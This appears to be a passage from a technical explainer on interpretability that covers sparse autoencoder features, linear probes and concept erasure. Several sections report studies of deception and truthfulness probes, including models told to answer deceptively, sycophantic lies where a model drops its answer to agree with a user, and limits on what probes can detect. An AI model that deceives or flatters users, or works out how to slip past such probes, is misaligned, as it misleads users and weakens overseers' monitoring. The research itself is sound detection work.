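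The proof assumes that every text has exactly k active atoms and that the autoencoder uses the same k. It also assumes that no atom always accompanies another, that the strengths spread over their whole range, and that the autoencoder's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Even then, the guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², T(n) is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the condition holds for a number of atoms proportional to √n. If the constant of proportionality is 1, that is 64 atoms for an autoencoder with 4,096 features. The theorem predicts that a growing number of common features will persist as autoencoders get larger, but not that most features will.

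### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. The vectors have 3,072 numbers in the Gemini model and 4,096 in the Nemotron model. For each model, the researchers trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. The number of active features rose from 32 in the smallest autoencoder to 128 in the largest.

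Two features can match if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least 0.7. Each feature is matched at most once per pair of autoencoders, and the set of matches is as large as possible. A feature is persistent if it has a match in every larger autoencoder. The following table also gives the share of Gemini features that matched a feature in an autoencoder of the same size trained from a different random starting point, or seed.

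| Number of features | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent | Gemini, matched with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The number of persistent Gemini features grew from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts. Chance can't explain this, because two random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Common features were also more likely to persist. In autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because any learning method will probably find frequent patterns more reliably.

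The threshold of 0.7 is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between matching vectors. One feature in the Gemini autoencoder with 2,048 features is roughly 0.85 times the vector for words beginning with "ab" plus 0.36 times the vector for words beginning with "a", both from the largest autoencoder. If those two vectors are perpendicular, the mixture has a cosine of 0.85 with the "ab" vector and counts as a match. When Peng and colleagues instead compared the strengths of features across texts and required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted at size 4,096. These figures are slightly lower than those for directions.

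The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different data sets will share the features common to both sets. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on five collections of texts, including one that contained data sets built from Wikipedia and one that left them out. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match in an autoencoder trained on another collection. For principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the share was often 0% and never more than 15%.

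Some of the five collections overlap, however, which makes agreement easier. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because when two of them have nearly equal variance, small changes in the data can rotate them freely within their plane. They may then fail to match even when the data sets have almost the same structure.

More importantly, the vectors in these tests are the final outputs of an embedding model, meant for comparing texts, while the hidden layers of a chat model have to support further computation and next-token prediction. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

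### Why features split as autoencoders grow

Researchers have often found that a broad feature in a small autoencoder splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, which they call feature splitting. If splitting continued indefinitely, there would be no final list of features. But Peng and colleagues predict that the broad feature returns once the autoencoder is large enough.

The table shows what share of the words with each two-letter beginning activated the Gemini model's feature for words beginning with "a".

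| Number of features | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

In the autoencoder with 2,048 features, narrower features for the beginnings "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead. The largest autoencoder had both a broad feature that covered nearly all the words and a narrow feature for each beginning.

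Three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat", show how this can happen. Suppose every dog or cat text also activates "pet". If the autoencoder has one feature for these atoms, the best choice is close to the pet vector. With two, it can use pet + dog and pet + cat. If the two atoms in each pair always activate with equal strength, this reconstructs every text exactly with one active feature instead of two, but no feature is active for all pets. With three features, the autoencoder can use a separate vector for each atom.

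The example also shows that a tight limit on active features encourages splitting. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features in the smaller autoencoders as well, the "a" feature was no longer temporarily lost. But the same change reduced the share of persistent Gemini features at size 4,096 from 72.6% to 58.7%. According to the theory, autoencoders recover atoms when k, the number of active features allowed, is right. Nobody knows the right k for a real model, so it is easier to explain away a failed prediction by blaming the choice of k.

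Families of this kind also violate the conditions for uniqueness, because "dog" never occurs without "pet". Suppose the pet vector is (1, 0), the dog vector is (0, 1), and their strengths are 2 and 1. The activation is (2, 1). We get the same activation with a dog vector of (−1, 1) if we raise the strength of pet to 3:

3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (−1, 1) = (2, 1).

This works for every dog text if we add the strength of dog to that of pet. Both descriptions agree on which texts are about dogs, but they give "dog" different directions. For such families, Peng and colleagues therefore prove that an autoencoder recovers when each concept is active, but not that it recovers the concept's vector.

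### Do different random seeds give the same features?

An autoencoder's matrices start as random numbers, determined by a seed. If the features belong to the network under study, changing the seed shouldn't change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

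Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial values, and searched each of the other 95 for a vector whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table shows this pattern for several types of autoencoder. The JumpReLU type keeps every activation above a threshold that it learns for each feature.

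| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The older ReLU type is very stable but reconstructs less of the activations. More training data helps only up to a point. As the researchers increased it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8%.

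The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability also depends on what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of features could still score highly in this random network, so a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence than the feature's reappearance across seeds.

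These results fit the recovery principle fairly well. Common features reappear but rare ones often don't, and in the Gemini tests the match between seeds fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the autoencoders grew and learned rarer features. But the results also fit a view without atoms, in which training reliably finds the frequent patterns and divides up the rest arbitrarily.

Linear algebra suggests why some features might never become consistent across training seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations by adding eight of 100 known vectors at a time. Eighty of the vectors pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With eight vectors active at a time, unique recovery needs every set of 16 columns of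 A to be linearly independent. Any set that includes three vectors from the plane fails this condition, because three vectors in a plane are always dependent. The activations therefore determine the plane but not the individual vectors in it.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The effective rank of the unstable vectors was about 59% to 65% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and the subspace found with one seed fitted the unstable vectors from other seeds well. But this subspace is large, and one with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of even a random vector. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

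### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts seem to need a plane rather than a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped autoencoder features with similar vectors and plotted the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "two days from Monday". Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer to match, which is evidence that the models use the circle to calculate.

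Roughly, they call a concept with several dimensions irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The seven days of the week, placed on a circle, are irreducible. If the parts never occurred together, all seven points would lie on two lines, but two lines meet a circle in at most four points. If the parts varied independently, the points would form a rectangular grid. Since seven is prime, that grid would be a single line, which meets a circle in at most two points.

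The circle is nevertheless a linear image of seven separate concepts. Let z have one entry for each day, with a 1 for the day in the text and zeros elsewhere. Such a list is called one-hot. Number the days from 0 to 6 and give day j the vector

cⱼ = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)).

If C is the matrix with these seven columns, then h = Cz spaces the days evenly around a circle. C has rank 2 and a five-dimensional kernel, but it still maps the seven one-hot lists to different points.

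A line can also separate each day from the other six. Used as a probe, Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 for the days two steps away and −0.90 for the days three steps away. A threshold at 0.8 therefore identifies Monday every time, and the same method works for the other days. The seven day vectors share two dimensions, but a researcher who looked only at the accuracy of these seven classifiers, which is perfect, might conclude that the model has seven separate day directions. No linear probe can read the strengths accurately. The best probe for Monday is Monday's vector times about 0.53, and its output is off by up to 0.47 from the correct value, which is 1 for Monday and 0 for the other days.

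The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions either, because both predict the right answers. Moving forward by two days rotates the circle by about 103 degrees and moves the 1 in a one-hot list by two places. Moving the 1 and then applying C gives the same result as applying C and then rotating.

In reply to the evidence for curved representations, Peng and colleagues argue that correlated strengths can produce them even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. Suppose the seven day vectors are perpendicular, and each day also activates its two neighbours at half strength. The activations then have rank 7. But after we subtract their mean, 81% of the variance lies in a single plane, where the days form a circle. A plot of the two largest principal components looks the same as for a true circle. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to check whether the remaining 19%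 also carries information about the day. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of autoencoder features recover curved structures for dates and for colour codes, which fits their view but doesn't show that the model uses those features separately.

An exact circle would also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Four features with non-negative strengths, pointing in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point of a plane with at most two active at a time. Any rotation of the axes works equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that concepts with several dimensions allow several valid sets of autoencoder features. If so, we should expect seeds to disagree.

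### Concepts stored by size

A 2024 paper by Csordás, Potts and colleagues describes a different exception. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a single vector, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the tokens along the same directions at every position, but at a different scale for each position. The researchers called these "onion" representations, because a decoder has to remove the largest layer before it can read the next. To test this, they learned the scale for each position and used it to replace individual tokens. Larger networks had linear representations.

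Ordinary two-digit numbers work in a similar way. The number 47 stores the digits 4 and 7 in one dimension as 10 × 4 + 7. The map from the two digits to the number is linear, and its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −10). Two different pairs of digits never differ by a multiple of this vector, because their second digits would have to differ by at least 10. The number therefore determines both digits, but no linear probe can read the second one, because it rises from 0 to 9 and then starts again as the number increases.

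So an onion can satisfy h = Az with a sparse z. But if "the second token is B" adds a tenth of the vector for "the first token is B", the two columns of A are parallel. This breaks the isometry condition, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, and an autoencoder with columns of length 1 would represent the two concepts as the same feature at different strengths.

The experiment shows that training can produce such codes, but the networks were small, their task was simple, and the results aren't direct evidence about transformers. Larger networks found linear solutions, which suggests that onions may form when a network has too few dimensions.

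### Is there a finite list of features?

The strong feature hypothesis goes further than h = Az. Under this hypothesis, a network's computation consists of operations on a finite list of features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand. A complete list of these features would then fully describe the network.

One objection is that the world can be divided into simple concepts in more than one way. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a large enough autoencoder could give every training text its own feature. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour vectors and three shape vectors. An autoencoder could learn these six features and use two for each coloured shape, or learn nine features such as "red square" and use one.

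The uniqueness theorem partly addresses this problem. The nine features work only if the strengths of each colour and shape are always in the same proportion. If a text can mention red strongly and square weakly, or the reverse, no single "red square" vector fits both cases, and the six-feature description becomes the sparser one that works. Peng and colleagues also compared their autoencoders with a clustering method that assigns each text to one group. Increasing the number of clusters only made them smaller, whereas larger autoencoders kept a similar number of broad features and added rarer ones. This is evidence against the idea that larger autoencoders only divide the same material more finely, although about half of the Gemini features at size 32,768 still weren't persistent.

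Another objection is that some directions may not represent anything a person would recognize. For example, a program that repeats a step needs a counter, whose value may not correspond to anything noticeable in the input or output. If a network stored such a value along a direction, someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly might find no pattern. This is a problem for the strong feature hypothesis but not for h = Az, which doesn't require atoms to be interpretable.

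The hardest objection is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many positions gave it the best score. The program stores the score, but it may have no variable for the reason the move is good. Similarly, a network could use many small steps to follow the rule for how a knight moves, with none of the steps representing the rule. Even if the network stored the rule along a direction, another part would have to apply it, so the explanation must eventually rest on what the parts do. Supporters of the feature approach can answer that researchers have found many directions that change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. Those findings show that some concepts have directions, but they don't show that all of them do.

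An incomplete list of features can be enough for a researcher who wants to find out whether a model represents a particular concept. But someone who concludes that a model has no concept of deception because no autoencoder feature matches it relies on the strong feature hypothesis. They also assume that the concept isn't in the tenth or so of the variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or among the features that training with another seed would have produced.

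## What does a successful linear probe show?

A researcher can test whether a model represents a concept by labeling some texts and training a linear probe for that concept alone.

### Training and testing a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a typical procedure to build a probe for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They turned each of 306 true statements into two conversations that differed only in the system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of a conversation. One system prompt described the assistant as honest, and the other described it as deceptive. In both conversations, the assistant's reply stopped five words before the end of the statement, so it could still become a truth or a lie. They used only the activations at the tokens of the reply, because the wording of the system prompt reveals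 the label.

Each text then supplies an activation h and a label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. Logistic regression looks for a vector b and a number c such that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b·h + c)))

is close to 1 when y = 1 and close to 0 when y = 0. It minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the correct label, plus a penalty α|b|² that favours short vectors. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this recipe to the activation at a sentence's last token and chooses α with a separate set of sentences. A simpler probe needs no fitting. It uses the mean difference Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of texts with and without the concept.

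The researcher then uses the probe to score texts that it wasn't fitted on. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Bajwa and Poesio held out a fifth of their statements, and three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on them.

A successful probe shows that a direction predicts the label on texts like those in the test. It doesn't show that h = Az. If one number in the activation were the cube of a concept's strength, h would not have this form, but a threshold on that number would classify the texts just as well. A successful probe also doesn't show that A is injective. In the earlier toy case, the probe (0, 0, 1) recovered "French" exactly, although cat, night and happy could not be separated. If the later layers of that toy model used only the first two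 numbers of the activation, "French" would not affect the output, but the probe would be just as accurate.

### Why a small training set fits any labels

A probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the entries of b and the constant c. Let H be the N × (d + 1) matrix whose rows are the N activations, each with a 1 added at the end. The probe's outputs are Hw, where w lists b and c. If H has full row rank, it is surjective, so some w gives +1 on every text labelled 1 and −1 on every other text, even if we chose the labels at random.

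This happens whenever N ≤ d + 1 and the activations are in general position, meaning that any d + 1 or fewer rows of H are linearly independent. With more texts, a probe can't match every list of outputs, but a classifier only has to get the signs right. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this is possible.

Let D = d + 1, and let C(N, D) be the number of ways to label N points that a linear classifier can separate. Now add another point. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to at least one separable labelling of all N + 1. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, D − 1) labellings allow this. Therefore

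C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1).

Starting from a single point, which has two labellings, this gives

C(N, D) = 2 × [number of subsets of N − 1 objects with at most D − 1 members].

In a plane, D is 3, and a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. In general, exactly half of the labellings are separable when N = 2D = 2(d + 1), because half of the subsets of 2D − 1 objects have at most D − 1 members.

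With d = 4,096, every labelling of up to 4,097 texts is linearly separable, as are half the labellings of 8,194 texts. The separable share falls sharply around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 texts to about 1% at 8,400.

Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on about 490 texts. For activations in general position, a probe could have fitted random labels perfectly, so perfect accuracy on the training texts would not be evidence about deception. With so few texts, many directions also separate the classes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, as its penalty vanishes, a logistic probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Another method, which divides the mean difference by the variation within each class, tends towards a direction perpendicular to all the differences between training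 texts of the same class. Every training text in a class gets the same score along that direction, but this apparently perfect separation is partly a result of the small sample.

A probe fitted to random labels should do no better than chance on new texts, because the training labels don't predict the new ones. Researchers often check this by shuffling the training labels and fitting the probe again. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models chose between three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy, which fell to about 33%, or chance level, after shuffling. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes of whether an answer to a medical question is correct, and an average of 0.488 with shuffled labels. But for the best layer of each model, the shuffled labels gave average AUROCs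 between 0.54 and 0.58, so choosing the best of many layers can make a useless probe look slightly informative.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new texts doesn't rule out shortcuts that work in both the training and test texts. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe might recognise each word and reproduce its usual part of speech, even if the activations contain no grammatical categories.

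Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

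| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but far better at memorising random ones. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be because a probe can recognise words more easily there.

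*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe predicted 74.5% of the random tags correctly, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. An activation that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag. High accuracy on the control task can therefore reflect what the activation contains as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

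Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a basic check, but recent studies often design the control to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer if copied into another run. Early activations helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

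A classifier that sees only the text is often a harder baseline to beat than chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed, with an accuracy of 63.6%. Chance was 10% and shuffled labels gave 10.6%, but a classifier based on word counts reached 54.6%, so most of what the probe detected was available from the choice of words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar control and also leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data, so that a probe can't rely on familiar settings.

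### Erasing a concept by lowering the rank

None of these controls tests whether the model uses a concept. One way to test this is to remove the concept from the activations and see how the model's behavior changes. A linear map that removes the concept must have less than full rank, because a new probe could undo an invertible map and recover the concept.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection ("null space" is another name for the kernel). They train a probe b, then replace each activation by

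h − (b·h)b / |b|².

Projecting out the probe's direction b sends b to zero and leaves every vector perpendicular to b unchanged. The probe then outputs zero for every text, but a new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so the method repeats the training and projection until linear probes fail. For a concept that is either present or absent, each round lowers the rank of the combined projection by one.

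They tested the method on word vectors and a gender label taken from each word's position along the direction "he" minus "she". This made the label linearly readable by construction, and a linear classifier began with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still got 85.0%.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed when a concept is linearly erased, meaning that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logistic regression loss. This happens exactly when every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label. For a concept that is either present or absent, these covariances form the vector q(1 − q)Δμ, where q is the share of texts with the concept and Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without it. The covariances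 are therefore all zero exactly when the two means are equal.

If the two class means are equal, every linear probe has the same average output on both classes. Replacing a probe's outputs within each class by their average can't increase a convex loss, by Jensen's inequality, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, moving the weight vector b slightly from zero towards Δμ lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

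A matrix P that transforms the activations also transforms their covariance with the label, which becomes a multiple of PΔμ. The kernel of P must therefore contain Δμ, and a rank loss of one is enough. Among all linear maps with an added constant that meet this condition, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. If Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, is invertible and μ is their overall mean, then

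h′ = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·Δμ)] Δμ, with v = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The formula uses v to compute one number, then subtracts a multiple of Δμ. It has the same form as the rank-one module that erased "cat" from the residual stream in the earlier example.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Cat again adds (1, 0) per unit of strength and happy adds (1, 1), with negative strengths of happy for sad texts. The example has four equally common texts. Two have no cat, one with happy at strength 1 and the other at −1. The other two have cat at strength 2, one with happy at strength 3 and the other at −3. The table gives their activations before and after each kind of erasure.

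| Text | Activation | After one null-space projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat, happy 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| No cat, happy −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Cat, happy 3 | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Cat, happy −3 | (−1, −3) | (−2, −2) | (−2, −3) |

The probe (1, −1) separates the classes with the widest margin, giving 2 for cat texts and 0 for the others. Projecting it away leaves class means of (1, 1) and (0, 0), so a linear probe can still get some information about the class. A second projection would remove that information, but it would also remove the only dimension left, and with it all information about happiness.

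To apply LEACE, we start with the original class means, (2, 0) and (0, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (6, 5) and (5, 5), so v is a multiple of (1, −1). The formula moves every text by 1 along the first axis, and both classes end with the mean (1, 0). The rank falls from 2 to 1, but the second number still gives the happiness exactly. Setting the first number to its average in all four texts would also make the means equal, but the mean squared change would be 6 instead of 1.

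The concept is still there for a nonlinear reader. After LEACE, the second number is 3 or −3 for cat texts and 1 or −1 for the others, so its square separates them. Two neurons can do the same, since

ReLU(h₂ − 2) + ReLU(−h₂ − 2)

is 1 for cat texts and 0 for the rest. A later feed-forward layer could compute this, so a model might go on using a concept after linear erasure. Nonlinear success is also weak evidence of use, because, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found, flexible enough nonlinear maps fit even randomly initialised models.

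The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. A threshold of 2 on the second number still classifies three of the four texts correctly, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. Suppose ten texts with a concept score 1 nine times and −9 once, while ten texts without it score −1 nine times and 9 once. Both averages are zero, but the text with the concept scores higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The equal-means condition also applies only to the whole set of texts, not to each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a probe may fail to detect gender across all professions and still detect it among nurses.

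### What erasure does to a language model

The difference in rank matters when researchers use erasure to test a model. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and null-space projection to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. LEACE lowered the rank of one layer's activations by 17, the most that 18 mutually exclusive labels can require. Twenty rounds of null-space projection lowered it by 360, and a linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. Erasure affected BERT's predictions most in layer 11 with LEACE and in layer 6 with null-space projection. Because null-space projection removed hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to know whether its effects come from losing parts of speech or something else.

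They then applied LEACE before every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model depends on directions that carry information about parts of speech, but it may also have lost other information. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. A model that lacked only parts of speech and could still use the rest of the context should do better than such guessing.

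### Do probe directions transfer to new kinds of text?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the type it was trained on, and also worked well on the other types. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user.

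In another dataset, the model was instructed to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general direction for truth and probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it. But a joint probe can succeed without a shared concept. If b₁ detects factual errors and gives a constant on sycophantic texts, and b₂ does the reverse, then b₁ + b₂ detects both.

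They could predict how well a probe would transfer, though not from the ordinary angle between two probe vectors. The cosine of that angle explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. The figure rose to 98% for

b₁ᵀΣb₂ / √((b₁ᵀΣb₁)(b₂ᵀΣb₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations and b₂ is a probe trained on the test dataset. This expression is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts. It ignores differences between the probes in the kernel of Σ, where the activations don't vary. Since b₂ already classifies those texts almost perfectly, it makes sense that a probe whose readings agree with it also does well.

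A deception probe's score can depend heavily on the test data. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.992 on a dataset in which, as in training, honest and deceptive examples had identical replies and differed only in the system prompt. On a role-playing dataset, where the replies also differed, the best score was 0.706. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes for Gemma 3 models failed when the style of the text changed, but that training on several styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98.

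### Does changing the direction change behaviour?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

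They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than the shared ones did. Part of the gap in flipped answers comes from how the features were selected, since the shared ones had to rank highly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Removing the probe-only features still flipped more answers than removing random ones, so the probe direction has some relevance to the answer.

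Sadeghi and Becker asked which direction is best for steering. They compared vectors of the form

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to separating the classes, and a large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, this vector is a multiple of (5 + λ, −5), so it moves from the probe vector (1, −1) to the representation vector (1, 0) as λ grows. Adding (1, −1) to an activation would be a poor way to add cat, because it equals two units of cat minus one unit of happy.

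They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, adjusting the strength of each vector so that all had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. The best vector for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best vector for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, counting ties. However, the mean difference isn't always a pure representation vector. If cat texts were also happier on average, the mean difference for cats would include some of the happy vector.

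The measured effect also depends on what counts as behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability that the model would call the assistant in a conversation deceptive. They also had another language model rate how deceptive Llama's own replies were, from 1 to 10. On the role-playing texts, the strongest positive steering with the mean difference moved this probability by 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive examples. The ratings of Llama's own replies never moved more than 1.3 points from their starting value of 6.7. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgement, and each average came from only 24 replies, so the test could have missed a small effect on behaviour.

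Ying and colleagues found that a direction that predicts truth across many kinds of text can be worse for steering than a narrower one. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering with directions specific to one kind of text raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. The narrower directions may have had an advantage, because most of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies.

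## What can the output layer pass on, and what can it not express?

A concept in the last layer's activation h can influence the next token only through the output layer W. W has far more rows than columns (128,256 against 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), so it can pass on everything in h but can produce almost none of the possible lists of token scores.

### Recovering the activation from the output

If W has full column rank, its left inverse recovers h from the token scores. The scores of any d tokens with independent rows are already enough, so in Llama-3.1-8B the scores of 4,096 suitable tokens determine the other 124,160. Such an output layer merges no concepts that the activation keeps apart. (Llama and similar models normalise h once more before multiplying it by W, so what we recover is the normalised vector.)

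Someone who sees only the probabilities knows slightly less. If wᵢ is row i of W, the softmax gives

ln pᵢ = wᵢ·h − z, where z = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

The number z is the same for every token, so two activations h and h′ give the same probabilities exactly when all the entries of W(h − h′) are equal. We can therefore recover h from the probabilities if and only if no non-zero vector u makes all the entries of Wu equal. Equivalently, W must have full column rank after we add a column of ones, which requires V to be at least d + 1.

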